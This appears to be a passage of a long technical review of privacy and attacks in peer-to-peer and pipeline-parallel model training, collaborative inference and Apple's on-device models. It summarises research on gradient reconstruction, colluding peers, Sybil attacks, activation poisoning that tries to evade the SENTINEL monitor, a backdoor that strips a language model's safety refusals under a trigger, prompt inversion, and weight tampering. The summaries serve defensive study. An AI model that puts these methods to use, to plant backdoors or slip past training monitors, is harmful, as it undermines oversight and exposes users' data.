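Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* that peer-to-peer training should be compared with training through a server that spies on participants, because people choose peer-to-peer training when they have no server they can trust. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is how much an observer's data reduces its uncertainty about someone's gradient. A spying server sees every gradient, while a spying peer sees only its neighbours'.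 With 100 peers and four neighbours each, that is 4 of the 99 other gradients, so the average leak to a peer is about 4% of the leak to a server. They proved that the average leak to a peer is always lower than the leak to a server unless every peer is connected to every other.

The calculation is correct, but it averages over peers who reveal everything and peers who reveal nothing. Each peer still shows its full update to four strangers instead of one operator. If each stranger had a 5% chance of being dishonest, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them was. A peer would then be safer with a server unless the operator was more than about 19% likely to be dishonest. According to the proof, the server is also more private when both arrangements use secure aggregation, because a sum over all peers hides each update better than a sum over a few neighbours.

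Ji and colleagues also question the evidence from membership inference. When they ran two such attacks on both arrangements, the results contradicted each other. This weakens the earlier study's comparison with federated users, which relied on one simple attack, but does not affect the reconstructed images or the state-override attack.

A different training method gives peers a stronger defence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, studied methods in which each pair of neighbours maintains auxiliary numbers that pull their two models towards agreement, instead of averaging the models. The neighbours exchange random starting values for these numbers over an encrypted connection and afterwards send only the changes. The random values hide each peer's gradients but do not affect the final model. An observer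 can still work out the change in a peer's gradient between rounds and the sum of the gradients in a connected group of honest peers.

The researchers proved that this never reveals more than a server would learn from individual gradients. They also simulated 50 peers training small neural networks on images. Reconstructions were consistently worse than in the centralised version for batches of one to eight images.

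The advantage disappears in some cases. In logistic regression, the change in a gradient is a scaled copy of the training example, so an attacker can recover the example exactly if each peer has only one. If all of a peer's neighbours collude, that peer is the only member of its connected group of honest peers, so the sum is its own gradient.

### Noise that grows with distance

Without a trusted server to add noise to the sum, each peer has to add its own. For the same privacy guarantee, this multiplies the squared error of the average by the number of peers. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) showed that gossip can avoid much of this extra error. Each peer adds noise once, and the peers then average repeatedly with their neighbours. By the time a value reaches a distant peer, it has mixed with many other values and their noise.

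Privacy loss can be calculated separately for each pair of peers. In a network of 2,000, a peer that takes part in 40 exchanges learns on average a fiftieth of what it would learn if it saw every message. The privacy benefit depends heavily on the shape of the network. In sparse networks that mix quickly, known as expanders, the trade-off between privacy and accuracy nearly matches that of a trusted server. A ring brings almost no improvement because values spread too slowly. A fully connected network in which all peers exchange at once also brings almost none, because every peer sees every other peer's first message. Secure aggregation, by contrast, works best in densely connected networks, so designers have to choose the protection before they choose the connections.

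Mixing does not protect a peer's data from its direct neighbours. They receive the value a peer sends with only that peer's noise added, so a peer that distrusts its neighbours must still add as much noise as if everyone could see its messages.

### Attacks from a distance

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that distance from an attacker in the network gives peers little protection without noise. They reconstructed data from peers that the attacker never communicated with.

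For example, suppose peers A, B and C are connected in a chain and hold the values 2, −1 and 5, and A wants to learn C's value. B first sends A its own value, −1. After one round of averaging, B has (2 − 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 and sends that. A knows its own value and B's, so it can calculate that C's must be 3 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 5. In a larger network, each message gives the attacker another equation, and with enough equations, it can solve for many peers' values at once.

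Training is harder to attack than plain averaging because the gradients change in every round. On a line of 31 peers with the attacker at one end, the researchers still reconstructed recognisable images from up to 28 steps away with a very simple classifier and up to 26 steps away with a small convolutional network. Ji and colleagues had counted peers who are not neighbours as revealing nothing, so their 4% figure is too low for networks like this.

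For the attack to work, the attacker must know the whole network and the weights used in averaging, and the gradients must change slowly. In the experiment, each peer had a single training example, and the learning rate for the convolutional network was 0.000001, while Pasquini and colleagues began training at 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that distance alone does not protect a peer, but it is weaker evidence of the risk in ordinary training.

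The newest attack comes partly from researchers who had argued for decentralisation. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers peers that use secure aggregation within each neighbourhood, so that each peer learns only a weighted sum of its neighbours' models. In a sparse network, peers with different neighbours receive different sums of the same hidden models. If enough of these peers collude, they can separate the models using lattice methods from codebreaking, even without knowing the averaging weights.

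The colluders need at least as many different sums as there are hidden models. In the tests, they made up 60 to 80% of the peers. The attack first produces a shortlist of possible averaging weights. With 10 peers, 6 of them colluding, the shortlist contained all the correct weights in 98% of trials, but had about 1,500 entries on average. With 8 colluding, it always contained them and had about 18 entries. With 20 peers, 14 of them colluding, the success rate was 72%. Knowing who is connected to whom helps the colluders eliminate wrong combinations. They can recover exact local updates only in the first round. After that, they can recover only the models that peers had before averaging.

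In a fully connected network with equal weights, every colluder receives the same sum, so the attack fails. This result supports the requirement that Pasquini and colleagues set four years earlier.

### Which assumptions decide the dispute

| Work | What peers send | Attacker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Models | Reads, sends false models and chooses its neighbours | A federated user and a federated server |
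| Ji and colleagues | Gradients, or only their sums | One peer that only reads | A server that sees every gradient, or only the sum |
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Changes to auxiliary numbers | Colluding peers and eavesdroppers that only read | A server that sees every gradient |
| Cyffers and colleagues | Values with noise | Peers that only read | A trusted server, and noise on every device |

The favourable results cover only peers that follow the protocol, so they apply better to a fixed group whose members have reasons to follow it, such as hospitals under contract, than to an open network of strangers.

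The comparison depends just as much on the type of server. A server that sees every update is a realistic baseline, since even Gboard mostly trained without secure aggregation. Decentralised training can expose less than such a server, particularly with the auxiliary-number method, but the evidence favours a server that uses secure aggregation or attested hardware. Removing the server therefore doesn't protect privacy by itself, and a peer-to-peer system needs its own protections.

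### Keeping out fake peers

Most defences rely on the assumption that attackers are a minority. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake participants, which can give attackers a majority. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the attacker can create an unlimited number of fake participants if the network cannot verify identities. One person with some rented computers may then be enough to form a coalition of 60%.

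*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) cites an experiment in which two fake participants were enough to make a shared model misclassify handwritten 1s as 7s.

Judging participants by the updates they send gives only limited protection. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several such defences in a simulated group of hospitals, measuring the results by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some defences adopted the update sent by the fake participants, which reduced the AUC to about 0.42. Another ignored participants whose updates were too similar, and kept the AUC at 0.888 even when 60% of participants were fake, because all the fakes sent the same update. But once each fake added its own noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which shared real medical patterns.

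The alternative is to check identities before anyone joins, for example by invitation or with credentials from a known institution. This adds work for honest users and requires someone to run the checks. It also does not protect against a genuine member who turns dishonest.

In *P4L*, by Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), nearby phones average their models without a server or an internet connection. One phone encrypts its weights, the others add theirs to the encrypted total in turn, and the first phone decrypts the result. This used less than 3 mAh of battery, a tiny fraction of a phone's charge. The design assumes that participants do not collude. In a group of three, the last phone receives the encrypted total of the other two. If the same person owns the first and last phones, they can decrypt that total and subtract the first phone's weights to get the remaining phone's weights.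 Privacy therefore depends heavily on the phones having different owners, but the system has no outside authority that could confirm this.

### Limiting what peers send and who receives it

In one form of robust averaging, each peer limits how far an incoming model can differ from its own, and moves any model beyond that limit closer before averaging. In the earlier example, the target had 1.3 and the attacker sent 32.4. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker's value becomes 1.4 and the average is 1.275 instead of 9. But the limit also changes an honest neighbour's 1.1 to 1.2, so the target learns less from others and its model stays closer to its own data. Pasquini and colleagues found that this form of averaging made the target's training data easier to infer. Peers that use robust averaging against poisoning therefore need another defence for privacy.

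Peers can protect their data by adding noise to the updates they share, though this makes the model less accurate. Noise limits what direct neighbours can learn and makes attacks by more distant peers less precise, whereas secure aggregation can fail if several peers collude. There has to be enough noise to protect against the least trusted neighbour, because mixing updates across the network doesn't hide a peer's update from its direct neighbours.

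Peers can also protect themselves by connecting only to people they trust, because the strongest attacks on models and gradients require the attacker to be connected to the target and all its neighbours. In a network of strangers, someone would have to assign the neighbours. A dishonest coordinator could then surround any target with its own machines, which would give it the powers of the server that the peers wanted to avoid.

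Cyffers and colleagues found that regularly changing the connections between peers spreads the privacy loss more evenly when peers add noise. El Mrini and colleagues warn that without noise, changing connections can weaken privacy because an attacker gets new direct neighbours over time. With four new neighbours per round, an attacker could receive models from all 99 other peers within 25 rounds.

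## Splitting one large model across strangers' computers

In most peer-to-peer training, every participant holds the whole model, which rules out nearly all volunteers once the model is large. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre processors. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one machine's share of a 4-billion-parameter model takes roughly 18 GB of graphics memory, so a high-end gaming card is enough.

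The drawback is that every machine has to build on half-finished calculations from strangers' machines. A dishonest participant can ruin the training of a shared model or plant a backdoor in it, and can also read people's prompts when they use the finished model.

### How a pipeline trains a model

Suppose four machines each hold one stage, a group of consecutive layers. The first runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the second. The second and third do the same with the activations they receive, and the fourth predicts the next token and measures the error.

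Information about the error then travels back. The fourth machine sends the third a gradient, a list with one number for each activation it received. Each number gives the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the error. The third machine uses the list to adjust its own weights and computes a similar list for the second. If fₛ stands for the layers of stage s, hₛ for the activations it sends forward, gₛ for the gradient it sends back and L for the error, then:

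hₛ = fₛ(hₛ₋₁)

gₛ = ∂L/∂hₛ₋₁

Machines that hold the same stage of the model process different text and average their weight changes, much as phones do in federated learning. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes this kind of training as well established.

### Why averaging does not protect the messages

Robust averaging can protect the weight changes that machines at the same stage exchange, but not the messages between stages. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, point out that a machine in a single pipeline receives only one message at each step and has nothing to compare it with. Even if the message is all zeros, the machine cannot tell whether this is correct, because it lacks the layers that produced the message.

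Several pipelines provide more messages to compare, but each message carries activations for a different piece of text, and activations vary a lot with the text. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared each message with the average of the others from the same step. This flagged every attacker, but 77% of the machines it flagged were honest, and training still went badly.

Lu and colleagues had one stage of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters reverse the sign of its activations in 70% of training steps. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, rose from 40 to 2,504 on Wikipedia text. Attacks in 30% of steps had mixed effects, and some improved the model. The researchers suspect overfitting in their set-up, so the results for weaker attacks are hard to interpret.

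Errors can also grow as they pass through later layers. Suppose a check tolerates deviations of up to 0.16, and each stage doubles any error it receives. If an attacker at the second stage introduces an error of 0.1, the error passes the check. The honest third stage then sends activations that are off by 0.2, and the check flags that stage instead of the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

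### How SENTINEL checks each message

SENTINEL comes from the company Pluralis Research. It places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages, and all messages pass through them. The verifiers do not repeat any of the model's calculations. Instead, they keep a moving average of the activations that each stage has sent and check whether new ones look similar:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (average of the stage's activations at step t)

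Here mₜ is the moving average after step t. With β at 0.9, the newest activations contribute a tenth and older ones gradually fade. A second moving average tracks gradients, with β at 0.8. For each new message h, the verifier calculates a distance D from the previous average:

D = Ω(h, mₜ₋₁)

Ω stands for any of four distance measures:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
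- The normalised Euclidean distance compares the two lists after rescaling both to the same average and spread.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers that have changed sign.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the overall distribution of the values.

The verifier then needs to know how much variation is normal. It looks at distances from the last 100 steps and finds the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of them fall. It flags a message if, for any of the four measures:

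|D − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

The factor k starts at the conventional 1.5, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.

For example, suppose the moving average is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1) and an honest machine sends (0.6, −0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The mean absolute difference is 0.1. If the quartiles are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the verifier accepts differences between 0.04 and 0.16, so the message passes. If the machine reverses all the signs in its message, the difference rises to 0.8 and the verifier flags it.

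Honest machines sometimes send unusual values, so the verifier usually bans a machine only after five violations, and it cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a machine immediately if the deviation is 100 times the threshold. To deal with the cascading effect, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in the affected batch. During the backward pass, it replaces the affected gradients with their moving average, so training continues and the attacker notices nothing.

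### Results against 75 attacks

Most of the experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two of the eight machines at a stage were malicious. The researchers measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged machines that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious machines that were flagged). They report testing more than 75 attack set-ups and getting F1 scores consistently above 90%.

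That description fits most attacks on activations, but not all the results. The table shows a selection. Loss is the model's final error on new text, so lower is better.

| Attack | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Noise added to activations | 88.0% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
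| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

The zeros attack left the model with a loss of 11.76, which is what it would get by guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. SENTINEL prevented this and banned most activation attackers within about seven steps. It also caught attackers who kept their own moving average to imitate normal behaviour.

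Detection was weaker in harder tests. When attackers used a mixture of methods and made up three of the eight machines at each stage, SENTINEL's F1 scores were between 87% and 90%. With the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 176 machines, SENTINEL's F1 score was 79.6% and it missed almost a third of the attackers. Even so, the model's loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, most of the machines that SENTINEL flagged were honest. The largest network had 256 machines but trained only the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

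### Who still has to be honest

SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers and the machines holding the first and last layers are honest. All machines must also be honest at the start of training, for about 1,000 steps in the experiments, because the early values change too quickly to give reliable thresholds. Pluralis expects the project's coordinator to provide the trusted machines, which brings back a central operator who handles every message. Verifiers are affordable because they need no graphics processor. The researchers estimate that each costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage.

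The remaining assumption is that fewer than half of the machines at any stage are malicious. If a verifier would flag more than half of a stage, it concludes that the training data has changed and flags none of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment keeps an honest majority at every stage, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of malicious machines b satisfies:

b ≤ dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

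Here p is the number of stages and d is the number of machines at each stage. For the main experiment, with 16 stages of eight machines, the right-hand side is negative at 99% certainty, so the proof guarantees nothing. With 16 machines at each stage, the proof allows five malicious machines out of 256.

The formula is cautious, but an exact calculation also gives a high risk. If 32 of the 128 machines were malicious and the coordinator assigned machines to stages at random, the chance that attackers made up half or more of at least one stage would be more than 80%. The experiments avoided this by putting exactly two malicious machines in each stage. A real network would need more machines per stage or a much smaller share of attackers, and fake participants make both harder to achieve.

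### Whether undetected attacks do little harm

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack small enough to escape detection is also too small to matter. They show that an undetected change to a message can be no larger than:

τ / (Λ (1 + γ))

Here τ is the detection threshold, γ is the share of malicious machines at the stage, and Λ measures how strongly the distance reacts to changes. They then prove that training still settles within a distance proportional to τ of a point where ordinary training could have stopped. The proof assumes a fixed threshold, but the real one keeps adjusting.

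The table broadly supports this for disruption. The worst undetected attack raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which is small compared with 11.76. But perplexity still rose from about 46 to 54, a noticeable drop in quality for an expensive training run.

The argument does not extend to backdoors, because loss is averaged over ordinary text, which does not contain a backdoor's trigger. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues demonstrated this in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that four machines were fine-tuning on financial conversations. The attacker controlled only the second stage and saw neither the input nor the output text. After the attack, the model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests without the trigger but only 6% with it, while the loss on ordinary text hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor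 still worked on more than 60% of requests.

The attacker has to know the original model and which layers their machine holds, which is realistic in an open network. However, the test was small, with only one machine at each stage. With eight machines per stage, the attacker's changes would also have to survive averaging with those from the other seven. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work, so it is unknown whether SENTINEL would detect the attack. SENTINEL's developers list backdoors among the remaining threats.

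### Repeating the work

A more direct check is to do each calculation twice. In the design by Lu and colleagues, each machine also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers, repeats that stage's calculation and raises an alarm if the results differ. An alarm does not show which machine is malicious, since it could be the one that raised the alarm. A trusted central server therefore relays the messages, which narrows the possible sources to two neighbouring stages, and training skips both for that step.

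A test of the defence used a GPT-2 model and an attack in half of the training steps. On scientific abstracts, perplexity under attack was 185 without the defence and 19 with it. With no attack, it was 35. The defended model probably did better than the unattacked one because skipping stages happened to reduce overfitting. The test shows that the defence stops the attack, but not that it improves models in general.

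Repeating every computation to check it takes about half of the network's computing power. Dolatabadi and colleagues say duplication detects attacks perfectly but processes 6,483 tokens per second, against 12,966 for SENTINEL. The second figure is exactly double the first, so the duplication speed looks calculated rather than measured. Checking a random sample would take less computing power, but they found that some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a sample would be likely to catch them.

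Duplication may be worth the extra computation because if a machine secretly alters its weights, its results no longer match those from the agreed copy. Neither team tested this, but the mismatch should expose a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted, provided it is larger than the rounding differences between processors.

### Checks in open training runs

The largest public runs have mostly avoided the problem by giving each participant a whole model or by choosing who may join. Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two runs that accepted only approved participants. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines. Nous Research's Psyche Consilience has 40 billion parameters and had reached 1.2 trillion training tokens.

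Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with the hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Their updates were checked using a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator tests how much a participant's update reduces the model's error on a small sample of text. Each participant is assigned different text to train on. If an update helps more with other text than with the assigned text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.

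The validator tests only some participants in each round, but it keeps a ranking over time and runs quick checks on everyone. It selects at most 20 updates and rescales them so that an unusually large one cannot dominate. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and described how the system pays participants in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are.

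Having a validator score each update rewards useful work without repeating all of it, but everyone has to trust the validator. The score measures error on ordinary text, so an update containing a backdoor could still score well. The validator also scores finished updates, so a pipeline would need a separate check for the messages between its stages.

### Reading prompts from the middle of a model

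Strangers can also share the work of running a trained model. BigScience's *Petals* lets a user load part of a model and connect to people who serve the rest. It supports models of up to 405 billion parameters and produces up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Newer software such as Mesh LLM (McKelvey, 2026) can also split a model across several machines.

The user's machine can hold the first layers, so the prompt never leaves it as text. The other machines receive only activations, but these reveal most of the prompt. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, split Llama-65B among four participants and tried to recover airline reviews from the activations. The last participant, who had to work back through 60 layers, recovered 88.4% of the tokens in the right positions, compared with 22.8%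 for the best earlier method. The second and third participants, who hold the middle layers, recovered 92.0% and 90.5%.

In one example, the attack garbled the flight number and the date at the start of a review but reproduced almost everything after that. Across all the reviews, it recovered about two-thirds of names and other key terms without error. Accuracy was above 90% on medical and legal texts.

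The attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for the models people usually share this way. Private fine-tuning offers little protection. The attack was still 85.4% accurate on a fine-tuned model when the attacker did not know how fine-tuning had changed the earlier layers. Neither SENTINEL nor duplication would detect the attack, because the attacker does all its calculations correctly and can analyse the activations later.

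Other researchers have reached similar results. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) includes a reconstructed Wikipedia passage that is still easy to follow, and *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) extends the threat to models that process images as well as text.

Qu and colleagues found no defence that stopped the attack without harming the model's answers or making it far too slow. Adding a little noise to the activations left the attack's accuracy at 87.7%. Ten times as much noise lowered it only to 79.5% and sharply reduced the quality of the model's answers. Rounding activations to 4 bits made the attack much less accurate but also damaged the answers. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would hide the prompt but is far too slow for large language models. The researchers advise users to keep sensitive information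 out of their prompts or to share a model only with people they trust.

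## Apple's built-in models: what can be read and changed on a device

Running a whole model on a phone keeps prompts off strangers' computers, but whoever has the phone also has the model's files. Apple's devices contain hundreds of such models. Most do a single job, such as sorting text messages, predicting when a battery should finish charging or ranking suggested contacts. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected these models and tested how easily an attacker could read, fool or alter them.

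The files came from an older iPhone X, a virtual iPhone (a phone simulated on another computer) and six of Apple's software images, the packages that install an operating system. The 1,137 artifacts included complete models, loose weight files and many copies. For example, 84 of the 100 compiled models for Apple TV matched a model in the software for other Apple devices. A flaw in one model can therefore affect several kinds of device.

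### Three routes onto the device

Apple delivers models in three ways:

- Built-in models are part of the operating system and change only when it does. They sit in the sealed system volume, a read-only part of the device's storage.
- Trial assets are alternative versions that Apple can send out separately from the operating system, to compare them with each other.
- Downloaded assets arrive when a device needs them and sit outside the system volume.

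The seal is a hash that covers everything in the system volume. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that the file system hashes every piece of data, then hashes those hashes together, and so on up to a single value. With four pieces of data A to D, a hash function H and the sign ‖ for joining two values, the calculation would be:

seal = H( H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(H(C) ‖ H(D)) )

Changing one byte of A changes its hash, H(A), then the hash above it, and finally the seal. Each time an iPhone starts, it compares the seal with a value that Apple has signed and starts the operating system only if they match. While the phone is running, the file system also hashes data as it reads it and blocks anything that doesn't match. iPhone and iPad users cannot turn these checks off.

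Apple delivers its large generative models differently, in separately sealed disk images. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reports 23 such images on a Mac with macOS 15.5, nearly all for AI features and totaling 7.2 GB. The system log showed that macOS validated each image and its manifest, a list describing its contents, before using it. By macOS 26.2 there were 28 images, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026). Their names suggest that they include a language model with 3 billion weights and an image generator. The weight files in the census by Agyemang and colleagues total only about 0.8 GB, so its results mainly concern small models and may not apply to these large ones.

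### Who the attacker might be

The researchers considered attackers with different levels of access. In the table, root access means full administrator rights, and a jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on the software a device will run.

| Attacker | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone far away | Send texts, emails or pictures that a model will process | Read or change anything on the device |
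| An ordinary app | Load models it can find and give them inputs | Change system files |
| Someone with root access to a normal phone | Read every model and change files outside the sealed volume | Change built-in models |
| Someone who controls how the phone starts, for example through a jailbreak | Suspend the seal and change built-in models | – |

The study assumes that everything Apple delivers is genuine, so it excludes dishonest Apple employees, harmful models sent through Apple's own channels and interference with downloads. The results therefore describe the risks to a genuine model after it reaches the device, and provide no evidence about the security of Apple's update channel.

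The attacker can also be the device's owner. This matters more for theft than for tampering. Every device of the same type has the same files, so one owner who extracts a model can give it to everyone, while an owner who alters a model affects only their own phone.

### Reading the weights

Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 had weights that anyone with the file could read. The researchers found them by sampling up to 64 KiB of each weight file and checking whether the bytes made sense as ordinary numbers, and by looking for formats that store weights openly.

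The other 769 artifacts were not necessarily better protected. The researchers found no encryption in any of the formats, and many files stored their numbers in a way the scan could not judge, so they regard 368 as a minimum. The scan could also overcount. It classed 281 weight files as readable, totaling 370 MiB, but 43 of them passed only because all the sampled values were the same. Without those 43, the total falls to 177 MiB.

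Apple's software images are publicly available, so anyone can read these files without breaking into a phone. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary developer tools can run. An attacker can therefore get working copies of many models as well as lists of numbers.

Someone who copies a model can avoid the cost of training one. The models the researchers recovered include the one that detects Siri's wake word, with its exact layers. A competitor could study or reuse it, though at some legal risk.

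### Using a copy to fool the original

A copy also helps an attacker prepare inputs that cause errors in the original model. The most effective methods use gradients to find the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer. The software that runs models on phones normally supports only inference, so it cannot calculate gradients. Attackers therefore used to develop these inputs on a similar model and hope that they would also work on the original.

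*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes a tool that restores the missing ability. The tool worked on 92.6% of 244 models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format. Attacks developed on the app's own model succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks developed on a similar model, and could use changes to the inputs that were a hundredth of the size.

Even simple changes to a message can fool Apple's text-message filter. Its main model labels each message as promotional or transactional (such as delivery notices and bank alerts). The version for Indian English labelled all 20 messages in a test set correctly, but when Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into the messages, it labelled 13 of them differently. The copies from the iPhone and iPad software gave identical results, so a spammer could test messages on a computer before sending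 them.

The 65% figure is imprecise because the test used only 20 messages. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Only ten of the messages were promotional, so at least three of the 13 changed labels must have gone from transactional to promotional, which would not help a spammer. The test also measured only the model's labels, not where the phone would have put the messages.

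The US version changed its answer on 14 of 20 messages, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers could not find the component that turns text into numbers for that model and had to build a substitute.

An attacker may not need to alter a phishing message to fool the filter. Its models labelled eight or nine out of ten invented phishing messages, unaltered, as transactional. The filter seems to detect advertising rather than fraud, and the US version treats any message with a promotional score below 0.85 as transactional.

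Encrypting the weights would not fix this, since a spammer could still test messages on a phone. The researchers suggest removing invisible characters before the model processes a message, which seems sensible, though they did not test it. Look-alike letters from other alphabets would need a separate check. Replacing Latin letters with similar Cyrillic ones changed half of the Indian-English model's answers.

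### Changing the weights

One of Apple's smallest models decides whether to group events or show the most recent one. On the virtual iPhone, replacing four of its weights, 16 bytes in total, switched its output from grouping events to showing the most recent one on seven of eight test inputs and produced an exact tie on the eighth. A 64-byte change to another model, which predicts whether someone will use a widget, reversed its answer on every test input.

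The first model's weight file is 208 bytes long, so the change affected a thirteenth of it. A change of the same size might have a smaller effect on a model with billions of weights. The researchers ran the altered models directly and did not observe the phone's own features acting on the wrong answers.

The inspected code did not check the weights when a model loaded. Core ML, Apple's software for running models, accepted any file in a valid format.

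The researchers changed the models only after jailbreaking the virtual phone and suspending its seal. Apple says that a phone with its seal intact checks all system data as it reads it, including data that is not program code, so it should reject altered weights before Core ML receives them. Root access alone would not have been enough to change the models on a normal phone. When the researchers restarted the virtual phone, the seal took effect again and the models gave their original answers.

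Agyemang and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls how a phone starts could make such changes permanent, because nothing checks the individual files afterwards. They also argue that the check is missing from Apple's platform itself, not just from their virtual phone. Both arguments are plausible, but an attacker would first need to jailbreak a current physical iPhone, which is likely to be much harder than jailbreaking a virtual one.

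They recommend checking a hash of each model when it loads, which would have caught every change they made. The benefit is limited for built-in models, because an attacker who can suspend the seal can probably disable this check too. The check would be more useful for files outside the sealed volume, which an attacker may be able to change with root access alone.

### Apple's response

The researchers sent Apple three reports. One was about a hand-gesture model that crashed any program that tried to load it, including in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad Pro. The other two were about internal build labels and storage addresses that Apple had left in model files.

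Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the problems crossed a security boundary. An app can only crash itself, for example. The researchers agree. They looked for a more serious effect on the system service that analyses photos and videos, but the service ran for 13.7 hours without crashing.

They did not report the missing weight check, because exploiting it requires control of the device. Apple's reply therefore does not cover it.

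### When personalisation looks like tampering

Eleven of the artifacts have a setting that lets software retrain them on the device. They are copies of three models: the two that the researchers altered and one that predicts the speed of a streaming connection. Such retraining can adapt a model to one person's habits without sending that person's data anywhere.

Retraining on the device also makes tampering harder to detect. Apple can sign a hash of the weights it ships, but it cannot predict the weights that will result from one person's habits. After retraining, the file no longer matches the signed hash, just as if an attacker had edited it. If a weight was 0.40 when Apple shipped it and is now 0.55, no one can tell from the number alone whether training or an attacker changed it.

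This is a weakness in the design, but the researchers did not see it cause a problem in use. Retraining never changed the models Apple shipped, and damaging the files that describe the retraining did not affect the models' answers.

A system that does personalise its models could keep a record of legitimate changes. For example, the training program could sign each new version with a key that no other program can use, and the device could keep the publisher's original as a fallback. Checking the signatures would reveal direct edits to the weights, but not poisoning of the training program's data.

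### Models inside other companies' apps

Other companies' apps often come with their own models, and each developer decides how to protect them. Apple offers encryption, but developers have to switch it on, according to its *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. The model then stays encrypted in storage, and Core ML decrypts it only in memory. Apple told developers in 2020 that the device fetches the key the first time the app loads the model.

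Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tested Apple's model encryption for a security consultancy. The encrypted files were unreadable and Pastuszak could not extract the key, so the weights stayed secret, but it was still possible to take control of the running app and use the model on any input.

Attackers can sometimes imitate a model just by using it freely. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which attackers recorded the answers of models in ten real apps and trained substitute models on those answers. Inputs designed to fool the substitutes also fooled the originals 66.6% of the time on average.

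Many Android apps have had weaker protection. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps. Attackers could therefore extract models from about 80% of the apps. These figures are several years old, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 tool that extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

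Encryption often fails to protect a model because the app has to decrypt it before running it, and an attacker can then copy it from memory. The attacker can do this on their own phone, where they control all the software, but reaching a model running on someone else's phone is much harder.

Attackers can also change an app's model and distribute the altered app. In one experiment, researchers added a backdoor to the models in 54 of 116 Android apps without using any training data. To harm anyone, an attacker would still have to persuade people to install the altered app.

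### Obfuscation, authorisation and watermarks

*Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main alternatives to encryption. One is protected hardware, and the others work mostly in software.

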